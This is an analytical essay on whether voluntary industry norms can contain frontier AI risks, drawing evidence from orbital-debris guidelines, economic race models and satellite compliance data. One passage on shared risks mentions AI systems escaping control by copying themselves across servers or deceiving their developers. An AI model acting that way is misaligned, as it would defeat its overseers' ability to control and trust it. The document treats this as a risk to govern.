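# Can voluntary industry norms contain the shared risks of frontier AI? The evidence from orbital debris

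## The debris guidelines and the AI safety commitments

Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages, and the fragments left when either breaks apart. The main space agencies have had common guidelines for limiting it since 2002. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, so operators and their governments have decided how closely to follow them. Because ground radars can track where a dead satellite ends up, there is a public record of what operators did.

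Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, have made similar voluntary commitments since 2023. These are public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. The companies compete for the same customers, and testing and safeguards take time and money. Whether two decades of voluntary debris rules can help predict how the AI promises will fare under that competition depends partly on whether the two problems are alike in relevant ways.

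### Commons, externalities and free-riding

The comparison relies mainly on three ideas from economics. A commons is a resource that many parties use, that is hard to keep anyone out of, and that each user can degrade for everyone. A fishing ground on the open sea is a commons because any boat may fish there, and each crew's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it, as when a dye works dumps waste into a river and the town downstream pays to clean the water. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising restraint oneself. If most boats stay in port during the spawning season, a crew that goes out anyway gets a good catch now and full stocks later.

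*Space Is a Great Commons. It's Time to Treat It as Such* (Silverstein and Panda, 2021) applies the first idea to Earth's orbits. Almost the only natural resource in near-Earth space is the volume of the orbits themselves, which is finite. Debris makes it worse for everyone. For instance, hardening satellites against impacts makes them heavier and therefore more expensive to launch, and latecomers bear this expense along with the countries that created the debris. An operator that abandons a satellite in a busy orbit keeps the fuel and service life that disposal would have used, but bears only a small part of the added collision risk.

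Governments disagree about whether to call space a global commons. The Obama administration used the phrase, but the first Trump administration said outright that the United States does not regard space as a global commons. This disagreement is about how states should govern space, and it does not change the incentive to leave a dead satellite where it is.

### Why debris stays up, and how it multiplies

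Two orbital regions matter most. Low Earth orbit extends from the surface up to 2,000 km and holds the large communications constellations. Geostationary orbit is a ring 35,786 km above the equator, where satellites match Earth's rotation and so stay above a fixed spot, which suits broadcasting and weather observation.

Atmospheric drag slows objects in the lower part of low Earth orbit until they fall and burn up, but it weakens quickly with height. According to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on debris, objects below 600 km normally come down within several years, objects at 800 km often take centuries, and those above 1,000 km normally stay up for a thousand years or more. Drag does not remove objects from geostationary orbit, so operators usually move retiring satellites to a "graveyard" orbit somewhat higher up. NASA estimates that about 50,000 large, trackable objects orbit Earth,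 along with perhaps 100 million millimetre-sized pieces.

The concern that orbital debris could create more debris goes back to Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978). In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, they argued that each collision produces fragments and each fragment makes further collisions more likely, so a belt of debris could begin to form around Earth before the end of the twentieth century. They added that early limits on launches and operations could delay it considerably.

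Thirty years later, *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) explained the mechanism more fully. The number of explosions and discarded parts grows in proportion to the number of objects in orbit. The collision rate grows with the square of that number, because every object can hit every other, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the rate. If the population rises steadily over time *t*, the collision rate rises as *t*² and total collisions as *t*³. Collisions must therefore eventually overtake all other sources of debris.

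Debris strikes at about 10 km per second on average, and at that speed each gram carries 50,000 joules. Tests on the ground and in orbit put the threshold for complete break-up at 40 joules per gram of target, so a fragment can shatter a satellite 1,250 times its own mass. The break-up leaves some 90 to 100 pieces, each heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same size. The 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 produced more than 1,500 fragments catalogued by radar.

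Whether drag removes fragments faster than collisions create them depends on how crowded an altitude is. Kessler and colleagues distinguished an unstable band, where fragments increase until they settle at a higher level, from a runaway band, where they keep increasing for as long as operators replace the intact objects. They judged everything between 600 and 1,700 km to be unstable already, with runaway conditions near 900 and 1,400 km. Contrary to the popular picture of a sudden catastrophe, they wrote, the cascade would take decades to change the environment much at the densities of 2010. This slowness is a problem for a voluntary norm, because an operator who saves fuel today may have left the business before the damage occurs.

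### What the 2002 guidelines contain

The international response came in October 2002, when the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) adopted its *space debris mitigation guidelines* by consensus. The IADC is a forum of government space agencies, and its eleven members at the time included those of the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and Europe. *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), describes the guidelines as non-binding. The agencies judged that debris still posed little risk to ordinary unmanned spacecraft, but they expected the risk to grow and wanted measures in place before it did.

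The guidelines have four aims. Operators should design spacecraft and rocket stages that release no debris in normal use, such as the lens covers that earlier missions threw away. They should prevent break-ups, mainly by draining leftover propellant, discharging batteries and venting pressure tanks after the mission, and they should not deliberately destroy satellites where the fragments would stay in orbit for a long time. They should carry out post-mission disposal, which means removing a satellite or rocket stage from a busy orbit when its work ends. Finally, they should estimate and limit the chance of hitting known objects.

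Disposal is the part with numbers attached. In low Earth orbit an object should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission, a limit now known as the 25-year rule. It covers satellites and also upper stages, the last parts of rockets, which reach orbit with the payload and may stay there. Near geostationary orbit the satellite should instead climb, by at least

235 km + (1,000 × *C*<sub>R</sub> × *A*/*m*)

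where *A*/*m* is its area in square metres divided by its dry mass in kilograms, and *C*<sub>R</sub>, usually between 1 and 2, describes how strongly sunlight pushes on it. With *C*<sub>R</sub> at 1.5 and *A*/*m* at 0.02, the climb comes to 265 km.

The IADC guidelines give operators a good deal of discretion. Operators of low satellites should dispose of them "whenever possible", and manoeuvres to avoid a collision "may be considered". In 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed guidelines based on the IADC's. The latest IADC revision (2025) keeps 25 years as the maximum time a satellite should stay in low orbit after its mission ends, and recommends that disposal succeed at least 90% of the time, although some authorities have moved to a 5-year rule.

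### Which AI risks are shared in the same sense

The harms at issue here fall on people who never chose to use the AI model that caused them. Much else that can go wrong with a model affects only its maker and its customers. The market can deal with a model that writes poor code, for example.

Catastrophic misuse is the clearest shared risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks were among the dangers that company policies most often cover. A pandemic that began with advice from one company's model would spread beyond that company's customers. A second shared risk is loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Some of the policies METR compared cover versions of this, such as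 models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. The third is a general lowering of safeguards. If one developer wins customers by testing less and releasing sooner, the others have a reason to test less too.

One can object that none of this is a commons problem, because a biological attack or an escaped AI system does not deplete a shared resource the way use depletes a commons. Such events are crimes or accidents, of the sort that societies already handle through public-safety law, as they do with explosives and chemical plants.

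The objection is largely right about how the harm arises. Ordinary, lawful use of orbit leaves debris, and the danger builds up from thousands of small, countable contributions, while ordinary use of a well-guarded model leaves nothing comparable. Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a partial exception. The company cannot recall the copies, so any dangerous ability in them stays available, much as a fragment at 1,000 km stays in orbit. The lowering of safeguards also resembles depletion, because it reduces how much caution each company can sustain. But companies or legislators can restore caution in a year or two, whereas they cannot remove debris by changing a policy or a law.

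The objection applies less to the incentives. A developer that skips a month of testing keeps all of the commercial gain and bears only a small part of the expected harm, while its rivals' precautions make it safer too. Voluntary norms in both fields have to overcome this externality and the opportunity to free-ride. The orbital record is therefore reasonable evidence about whether firms keep costly promises to one another, but much weaker evidence about how AI risk accumulates.

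The match is imperfect even on incentives. Satellite operators are the most likely victims of debris, and a company with thousands of satellites at one altitude has a strong private reason to keep that altitude clean. An AI developer would suffer from a pandemic no more than anyone else, apart from the scandal and regulation that might follow. If that difference matters, the orbital record gives too optimistic a picture of what to expect from AI companies.

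### The AI promises, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On safety, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights and to reward people who report flaws. On trust, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each model can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. None of the eight commits a company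 to hold back a model that does badly in its tests.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In July 2023 the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, but from September 2023 they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

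The next round of commitments, in May 2024, went further. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu of China and G42 of Abu Dhabi, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, in time for a summit in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until adequate safeguards exist. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may change its approach if it publishes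 its reasons. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025).

Companies had begun publishing frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Most set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI required safeguards before release for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for "Critical" capability. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

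### What it would mean for a norm to hold

Here, a norm holds if enough parties follow it even when that means giving something up, and if the risk stays within bounds as a result.

The first question is whether compliance requires any sacrifice, because often it doesn't. A satellite operating at 400 km will fall within a few years whatever its owner does, because air drag brings it down. Meeting a disposal limit this way, without acting, is natural compliance. Active compliance takes a deliberate manoeuvre that uses fuel, money or service life. Only active compliance shows that the norm affects behaviour, so a headline rate that mixes the two can badly overstate the norm's effect. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reports that constellations meet the 25-year limit almost 90% of the time simply through their choice of low orbits. AI companies can also keep a promise without acting, for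 example by pledging strict safeguards for a capability their models do not yet have. Such a pledge is tested when a finished model crosses the capability threshold and a rival is about to release its own.

The number of parties that must comply depends on how the harm adds up. In orbit it is roughly cumulative, so a 90% success rate is much better than 50%, though a single reckless act can still undo years of restraint. The catalogue of objects grew more slowly between 1989 and 2007 than before, partly because operators had stopped certain rocket stages from exploding. Kessler and colleagues showed that one deliberate collision in 2007 and one accidental collision in 2009 returned it to its earlier growth line. Partial compliance gives less protection against AI misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model that is good enough, so the care taken by nine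 developers is little protection if the tenth takes none. Coverage so far is patchy. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a full framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

Finally, a norm may be too weak even if everyone follows it. Kessler and colleagues calculated that even 100% compliance with the 25-year rule would not stop debris from growing, because so many old objects cannot manoeuvre. In their simulations, growth stopped when 90% compliance was combined with removing five large derelicts a year. ESA now expects the debris population in low orbit to grow even if nobody launches anything again. It projects that if current behaviour continues, the risk over 200 years will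 reach four times the level it treats as a first target for sustainability. That index is open to dispute, but it allows outsiders to judge risk separately from compliance. AI has no agreed measure of this kind. Each company sets its own thresholds, nobody adds up the risk that remains beneath them, and the White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, came with no mechanism even for monitoring whether signatories kept them.

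## What economic models predict for orbit and for AI

Companies will keep following a costly norm only if they think the benefits justify the cost. Economists have tried to predict when that will happen for satellites and AI by modeling what each company gains and loses from restraint. The models are simple, and many of their numbers are guesses. They are useful here mainly for identifying which features of an industry determine whether companies benefit from restraint.

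### When disposal pays for itself

Suppose that disposing of a dead satellite costs its owner 1 and prevents collision damage worth 4, which would fall on operators in proportion to the size of their fleets. Disposal benefits the industry as a whole, but an operator with a tenth of the satellites saves itself only 0.4, so it leaves the satellite in orbit. In an industry of ten such operators, nobody disposes of dead satellites, although all ten would be better off if they all did. An operator with 60% of the satellites saves itself 2.4, so it disposes of the satellite voluntarily.

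In general, an operator complies voluntarily when its share of the harm exceeds the cost of disposal divided by the damage averted, here 25%. Cheaper disposal lowers this threshold. If the cost fell to 0.3, even the operator with a tenth of the satellites would comply. A charge for abandoning satellites would also work. Economists would normally set it at 3.6 for the small operator, the part of the damage that falls on others.

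This arithmetic leaves out what other operators do. In a chapter for the OECD, Iacomino, Rossi and Saputo argued that an operator has a weak incentive to dispose of its satellites both when few others do so and when nearly all do. In the first case, its effort barely changes the risk of collision. In the second, the orbit is already fairly safe, and the operator is tempted to leave disposal to the others. The three researchers expected disposal to spread gradually even where it is profitable, which leaves room for free-riding in the meantime.

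### Models of a crowded orbit

Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) modeled this externality by combining the physics of debris with the economics of launching. They began with open access, where anyone may launch and companies keep adding satellites as long as one more looks profitable. No company accounts for the collision risk that its new satellite creates for those already in orbit, so companies launch too many.

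They then added an orbital-use fee, a yearly charge on each satellite. The best fee in their model rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. They projected that the fee would raise the satellite industry's long-run value to around $3 trillion by 2040, compared with around $600 billion under business as usual. According to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, every country would have to charge the same fee per unit of collision risk, though each could keep its own revenue. Otherwise, operators would presumably register their satellites wherever the fee was lowest.

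The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. Rao told ZME Science that the team had plenty of data on where each object is and when it will come down, but much less on what individual satellites cost and earn, so it used highly aggregated figures for the whole sector.

In the model by Rao and colleagues, removing debris sometimes made the economic damage worse, because a cleaner orbit attracted more launches. Iacomino and colleagues simulated 150 years of traffic in low Earth orbit and found that removing four large derelicts a year from 2028 left about 10% fewer objects and 11 to 15% fewer collisions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Iacomino and colleagues fixed the launch rate in advance, while the companies in the other model launch more when the orbit is cleaner.

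The same simulations compared a lenient rule that most operators follow with a strict one that fewer follow. Raising compliance with the 25-year rule from 50% to 80%, along with slightly better collision avoidance, cut the number of objects by 25% and collisions by about 26%. A 5-year rule with 60% compliance did worse than the 25-year rule with 80%, by about 11% in objects and 5% in collisions. The stricter rule did as well or slightly better at first, but abandoned satellites kept accumulating. Iacomino and colleagues chose these compliance rates as assumptions, so the simulations show that a drop in compliance from 80% to 60% would outweigh the benefit of the stricter rule, but not that adopting it would cause such a drop.

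*OPUS* (2023), a later model that includes both large constellations and smaller operators, compares disposal rules with fees that depend on the expected chance of collision. Under such a fee, operators use the higher orbits while these are clear, then cluster in lower ones as the higher orbits fill and the fee rises. A 5-year disposal rule keeps operators out of the higher orbits from the start, but an operator that complies fully can still add to congestion in its own orbit and has no continuing reason to avoid doing so.

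Open access describes many small operators reasonably well, but a few companies now own a large part of the active fleet. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* (Guyot, Rao and Rouillon, 2023) models two companies selling internet service to 10 million customers. The leader picks an altitude and a fleet size that it cannot later change, the follower responds, and then both set prices. In the model, satellites avoid one another successfully, but each manoeuvre interrupts service.

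The leader puts 29,750 satellites at 500 km, close to the cheapest altitude, and takes 83% of the market. The follower ends up at 603 km with 1,945 satellites and a service that works 69% of the time. A pair of constellations designed for the public benefit would be worth about $1.1 billion a year more, a gain of roughly 12%, but would also need about 17% more avoidance manoeuvres than the competing ones. In this model, competition between two companies therefore gives customers a worse service but does not overcrowd the orbit. Guyot and colleagues note that in other industries, concentrated ownership has sometimes been better for a shared resource than open access, which fits the example of the operator with 60% of the satellites. We can learn little about abandoned satellites from their model, though, because it assumes that active ones avoid every collision.

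### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of competition over AI safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if its own AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so *e* measures how much the team minds losing. When *µ* is small, the winner depends more on how much safety each team gives up than on its capability.

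Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

with full safety whenever *µ* is at least *en*. For two teams with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions.

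The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too. But when capability matters a good deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

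In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources were split among more firms, a larger share went to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms raced even though reaching artificial general intelligence had a negative expected value for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A company that devotes more finishes sooner, but less safety knowledge has accumulated by the time its models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any company destroys the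 value of all three.

A company in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the delay removes enough risk. Gan derived the hurdle as

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning the market, and *π* the share of the total value that goes to the winner. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule for all three companies the hurdle is only 0.25 points, because slowing down together hands nobody the prize and the rule takes the whole risk into account. The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

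The 75% risk is an input to the model, so it isn't evidence that a race would be that dangerous. It comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that the racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. With an input of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 4%, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If one company slows to the common-rule pace by itself, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. The model therefore gives some support to the objection, raised by Anthropic and others, that a company which slows down alone may lose its lead, although slowing down alone still lowers the risk substantially.

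Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model they race as before. If every company raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit. Satellite companies similarly respond to debris removal by launching more satellites.

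### When restraint can enforce itself

Companies deal with one another repeatedly, so the prospect of retaliation may keep them cooperating when a single encounter would not. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) named five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a large loss if nobody does, a small loss from being the only one to act responsibly, and a small gain from cutting corners when others don't.

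A standard game shows how these combine. Two companies each get 3 per round if both show restraint (*R*) and 1 if both cheat (*P*). A company that cheats while the other holds back gets 5 (*T*), and its victim gets 0. In a single round, cheating pays whatever the other company does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now let the game continue indefinitely, and let each company show restraint until the other cheats, then cheat forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Write *δ* for the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice if

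*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the cheat stays hidden, the cheater collects 5 for *k* rounds before its rival reacts, and the condition becomes

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With four hidden rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.84.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a company discounts profits at 10% a year and sees a one-in-five chance each year that the race will end. With rounds of one year, its discount factor is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. The company keeps its word if cheating is detected within two years, but not if detection takes three.

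Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, develop a much more detailed version with two AI firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Capability raises a firm's own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to keep racing from the point where capability equals safety.

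If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because each would rather race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off at a safe pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it races from the outset (0.3396 against 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit).

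Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival's retaliation will not undo. For example, if firms doing safety research advance at half of top speed, one that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the intermediate range of danger, firms keep to a safe pace only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

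This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the danger, but companies can do different things with the information in the two models. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they see it happen. Gan is pessimistic about voluntary pledges for a similar reason. The companies in that model set a constant research share and never react to a broken promise, so the threat of retaliation can't deter anyone.

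*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too. If winning has value *W* and doom is a loss of *D*, building alone is a bad bet once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. An agreement would then need no punishment, only assurance that the other side was keeping to it, which the post concedes is the hard part. One commenter objected that some people, such as an executive who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age, might consider winning as good as doom is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

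Evidence on how people play such games is limited. Participants in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's last move, much as the repeated game assumes, and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a game of this type. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices can make the company lose everything it has earned. Only the company that took the risk bears that loss, so games like this are useful for studying rivalry and retaliation but much less useful for studying risks that companies impose on everyone else.

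### Ostrom's conditions for a self-governed commons

In these models, companies that do not trust each other calculate separately. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had done better than that. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, without either private ownership or control by the state. She found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

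1. The boundaries of the resource, and of the group entitled to use it, are clear.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they take.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and the users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
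6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, local arrangements sit within wider ones.

Orbit meets few of these conditions. Even the boundary of the user group is contested. In *Governing outer space as a commons is critical for addressing commons*, Janssen and Yap describe two readings of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, one in which space is open to every state and another in which humanity owns it collectively, which would justify limits on use.

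In *Tackling the Space Debris Problem*, Lambach and Wesel doubted that Ostrom's principles, drawn from villages, would apply on a global scale, where reputation and a shared culture are much harder to build. They used seven principles that Paul Stern had adapted from Ostrom's for global resources. They judged that debris governance in 2021 satisfied two of the seven, since scientists understood the orbital environment well and officials generally relied on good science. Monitoring was technically good, but national tracking systems overlapped without sharing enough data, and some data was secret. Companies had little say in the main UN committee, the many other forums lacked links with one another, and institutions adapted slowly. The UN guidelines also gave nobody the power to review or punish non-compliance.

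They propose what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many centres make decisions independently and coordinate with one another. They consider this more realistic than a new treaty because the major space powers have little interest in binding rules. The argument is plausible, but it rests on their reading of the institutions. They did not test whether operators dispose of more satellites where more of the principles hold.

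Frontier AI has one advantage by Ostrom's standards, because its developers are few and easy to identify. It is weaker on monitoring, and its voluntary commitments include nothing like the graduated penalties she describes.

### Orbit and AI compared

Seven features do most of the work in these models.

| Feature | Earth orbit | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Fuel and service life; nothing at low altitudes | Delayed products and perhaps a lost lead |
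| Share of the harm that returns to the actor | Larger for larger fleets | Large if a catastrophe ruins everyone, small for most misuse |
| Do rivals gain from one's restraint? | Yes, through a cleaner orbit | Yes, through a cleaner record for the industry and a better chance of leading the market |
| Visibility of cheating | High; radar finds abandoned satellites | Low until release |
| Number of actors | Many operators, a few with very large fleets | A few companies at the frontier, others close behind |
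| Speed of change | Decades | Months to years |
| Tolerance of a single failure | Usually high | Possibly none |

The cost of restraint is uncertain for both orbit and AI. Iacomino and colleagues put the fuel for disposal at up to 20% of a spacecraft's mass, but electric propulsion reduces it. Gan's model omits companies' revenue from customers during the race. It may therefore overstate the cost of slowing down, because a company could recover some of that cost by moving computing power from research to paying customers.

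The assumption that companies bear harm in proportion to fleet size is convenient but unrealistic. In Guyot and colleagues' model, the two constellations are so far apart that neither ever has to dodge the other. By the same logic, a company with most of its satellites at 500 km may care little about a dead rocket stage at 900 km. For AI, how much of the harm a company bears depends on the kind of harm. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, assumes a catastrophe that destroys every company, which gives each a strong selfish reason to take care. A cyberattack by a customer would give them a far weaker reason.

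The third feature separates the two industries most clearly. An operator that disposes of its satellites loses little business to rivals, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may lose its position. How much this matters is debatable. Gan estimates that the contest for the market accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Both figures are averages of two methods of calculation. Satellite operators also compete, but for the best altitude, as the follower stuck at 603 km illustrates.

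Orbit and AI differ less in visibility than the table suggests. Tracking systems miss small fragments, and governments withhold some data. In AI, evaluators with inside access can shorten the delay before rivals learn of a new capability. They may find it harder to establish whether a company tested its model properly, and many of the AI commitments concern such testing.

Restraint should be easier with fewer actors, but Gan finds that individual companies may slow down as others join if each additional company brings its own fixed hazard. Total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated. Models also differ on who the players are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal sides, in line with the US-China rivalry, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may belong in it.

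In a fast AI race, the people who made the decisions could face the consequences themselves, which rarely happens with slow-growing debris. But a fast race also leaves fewer rounds in which to detect and punish cheating. Nobody knows how fast it would be. The forecasts Gan cites for the length of this period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Finally, the economic models of AI differ on whether one careless company can undo the other companies' precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's precautions count, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk depends on the most capable firm. Gan's model adds up the hazards of all the companies, so each careful company reduces the total, much as each disposal does in orbit. The right assumption probably varies with the danger, because misuse depends mostly on the least guarded AI system, while accidents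 during development may well add up across companies.

### Four predictions

The models disagree about a good deal, but together they support four predictions that the records of satellite operators and AI companies can test.

1. Companies keep cheap promises and drop costly ones. Operators should miss disposal limits more often where compliance has to be active. AI companies should publish policies more reliably than they delay products. Repeated cases of companies giving up revenue or a lead to keep a pledge would count against this.

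2. Actors with large stakes comply more. Operators of big fleets should dispose of their satellites more reliably than small operators at the same altitude. The comparison has to hold altitude fixed, because large fleets often fly low. For AI the prediction is weaker, since no developer bears most of the harm from misuse.

3. Companies behave better where others can see what they do. They should keep promises that outsiders can check quickly, such as publishing a document by a certain date, more often than promises about internal testing or security. A difficulty is that the visible promises are often the cheap ones as well, so a fair test needs promises of similar cost.

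4. High average compliance may still not be enough. In orbit, old derelicts can keep debris growing even at full compliance. In AI, an average across companies is a poor guide wherever the risk depends on the least careful developer or on the one in front.

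## How often satellite operators comply

Published rates of compliance with the 25-year rule run from 5% to 99%. Much of the spread comes from which satellites the analyst counts, though operators also behave very differently from one another. Satellites in low enough orbits fall in time without any action by the operator, so a rate that covers every satellite mostly reflects how low satellites fly. A rate limited to satellites too high to fall in time is better evidence of whether operators will pay for disposal.

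The main source is the European Space Agency's yearly report on the space environment. The tenth edition, published in May 2026, covers satellites whose missions ended by 2024. ESA issued a revised version in September.

### How ESA infers compliance from tracking data

ESA assesses compliance from the orbits recorded in American and Russian tracking catalogues rather than from operators' own accounts, because it cannot identify every owner and some might not reply.

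ESA first has to decide when a mission ended. A working satellite makes small, regular manoeuvres to hold its orbit, so ESA treats the mission as over once a full calendar year has passed without one. ESA doesn't need to wait if the operator steers the satellite into the atmosphere. Satellites without engines never manoeuvre, so ESA estimates when their missions ended from how long other satellites of the same type usually last.

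ESA then predicts how long the dead satellite will stay in orbit. It estimates from the satellite's motion how strongly the thin air slows it, and calculates the orbit forward until re-entry. High solar activity increases drag, so when the prediction falls between 5 and 50 years, ESA repeats the calculation with start dates spread over the 11-year solar cycle. It uses the median result for most orbits and the more cautious 90th percentile for very elongated ones.

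Finally, ESA compares the orbit where the satellite worked with the one where it ended up. Suppose a satellite worked at 800 km, where a dead object often stays for centuries. If it never leaves, ESA records "no attempt". If it moves down to an orbit from which it will fall in 40 years, ESA records an "insufficient attempt". If it will fall in 15 years, ESA records a "successful attempt". A satellite that worked at 450 km and was switched off there is "naturally compliant".

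Some operators recorded as making "no attempt" could not have moved their satellites, because the satellites had broken down or had no engine. According to SatNews, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, told a webinar in 2020 that many satellites fail at launch and become junk immediately. Tracking data cannot distinguish operators who were unable to move a satellite from those who neglected to, although operators also choose whether to launch an unreliable satellite, or one without an engine, into a high orbit.

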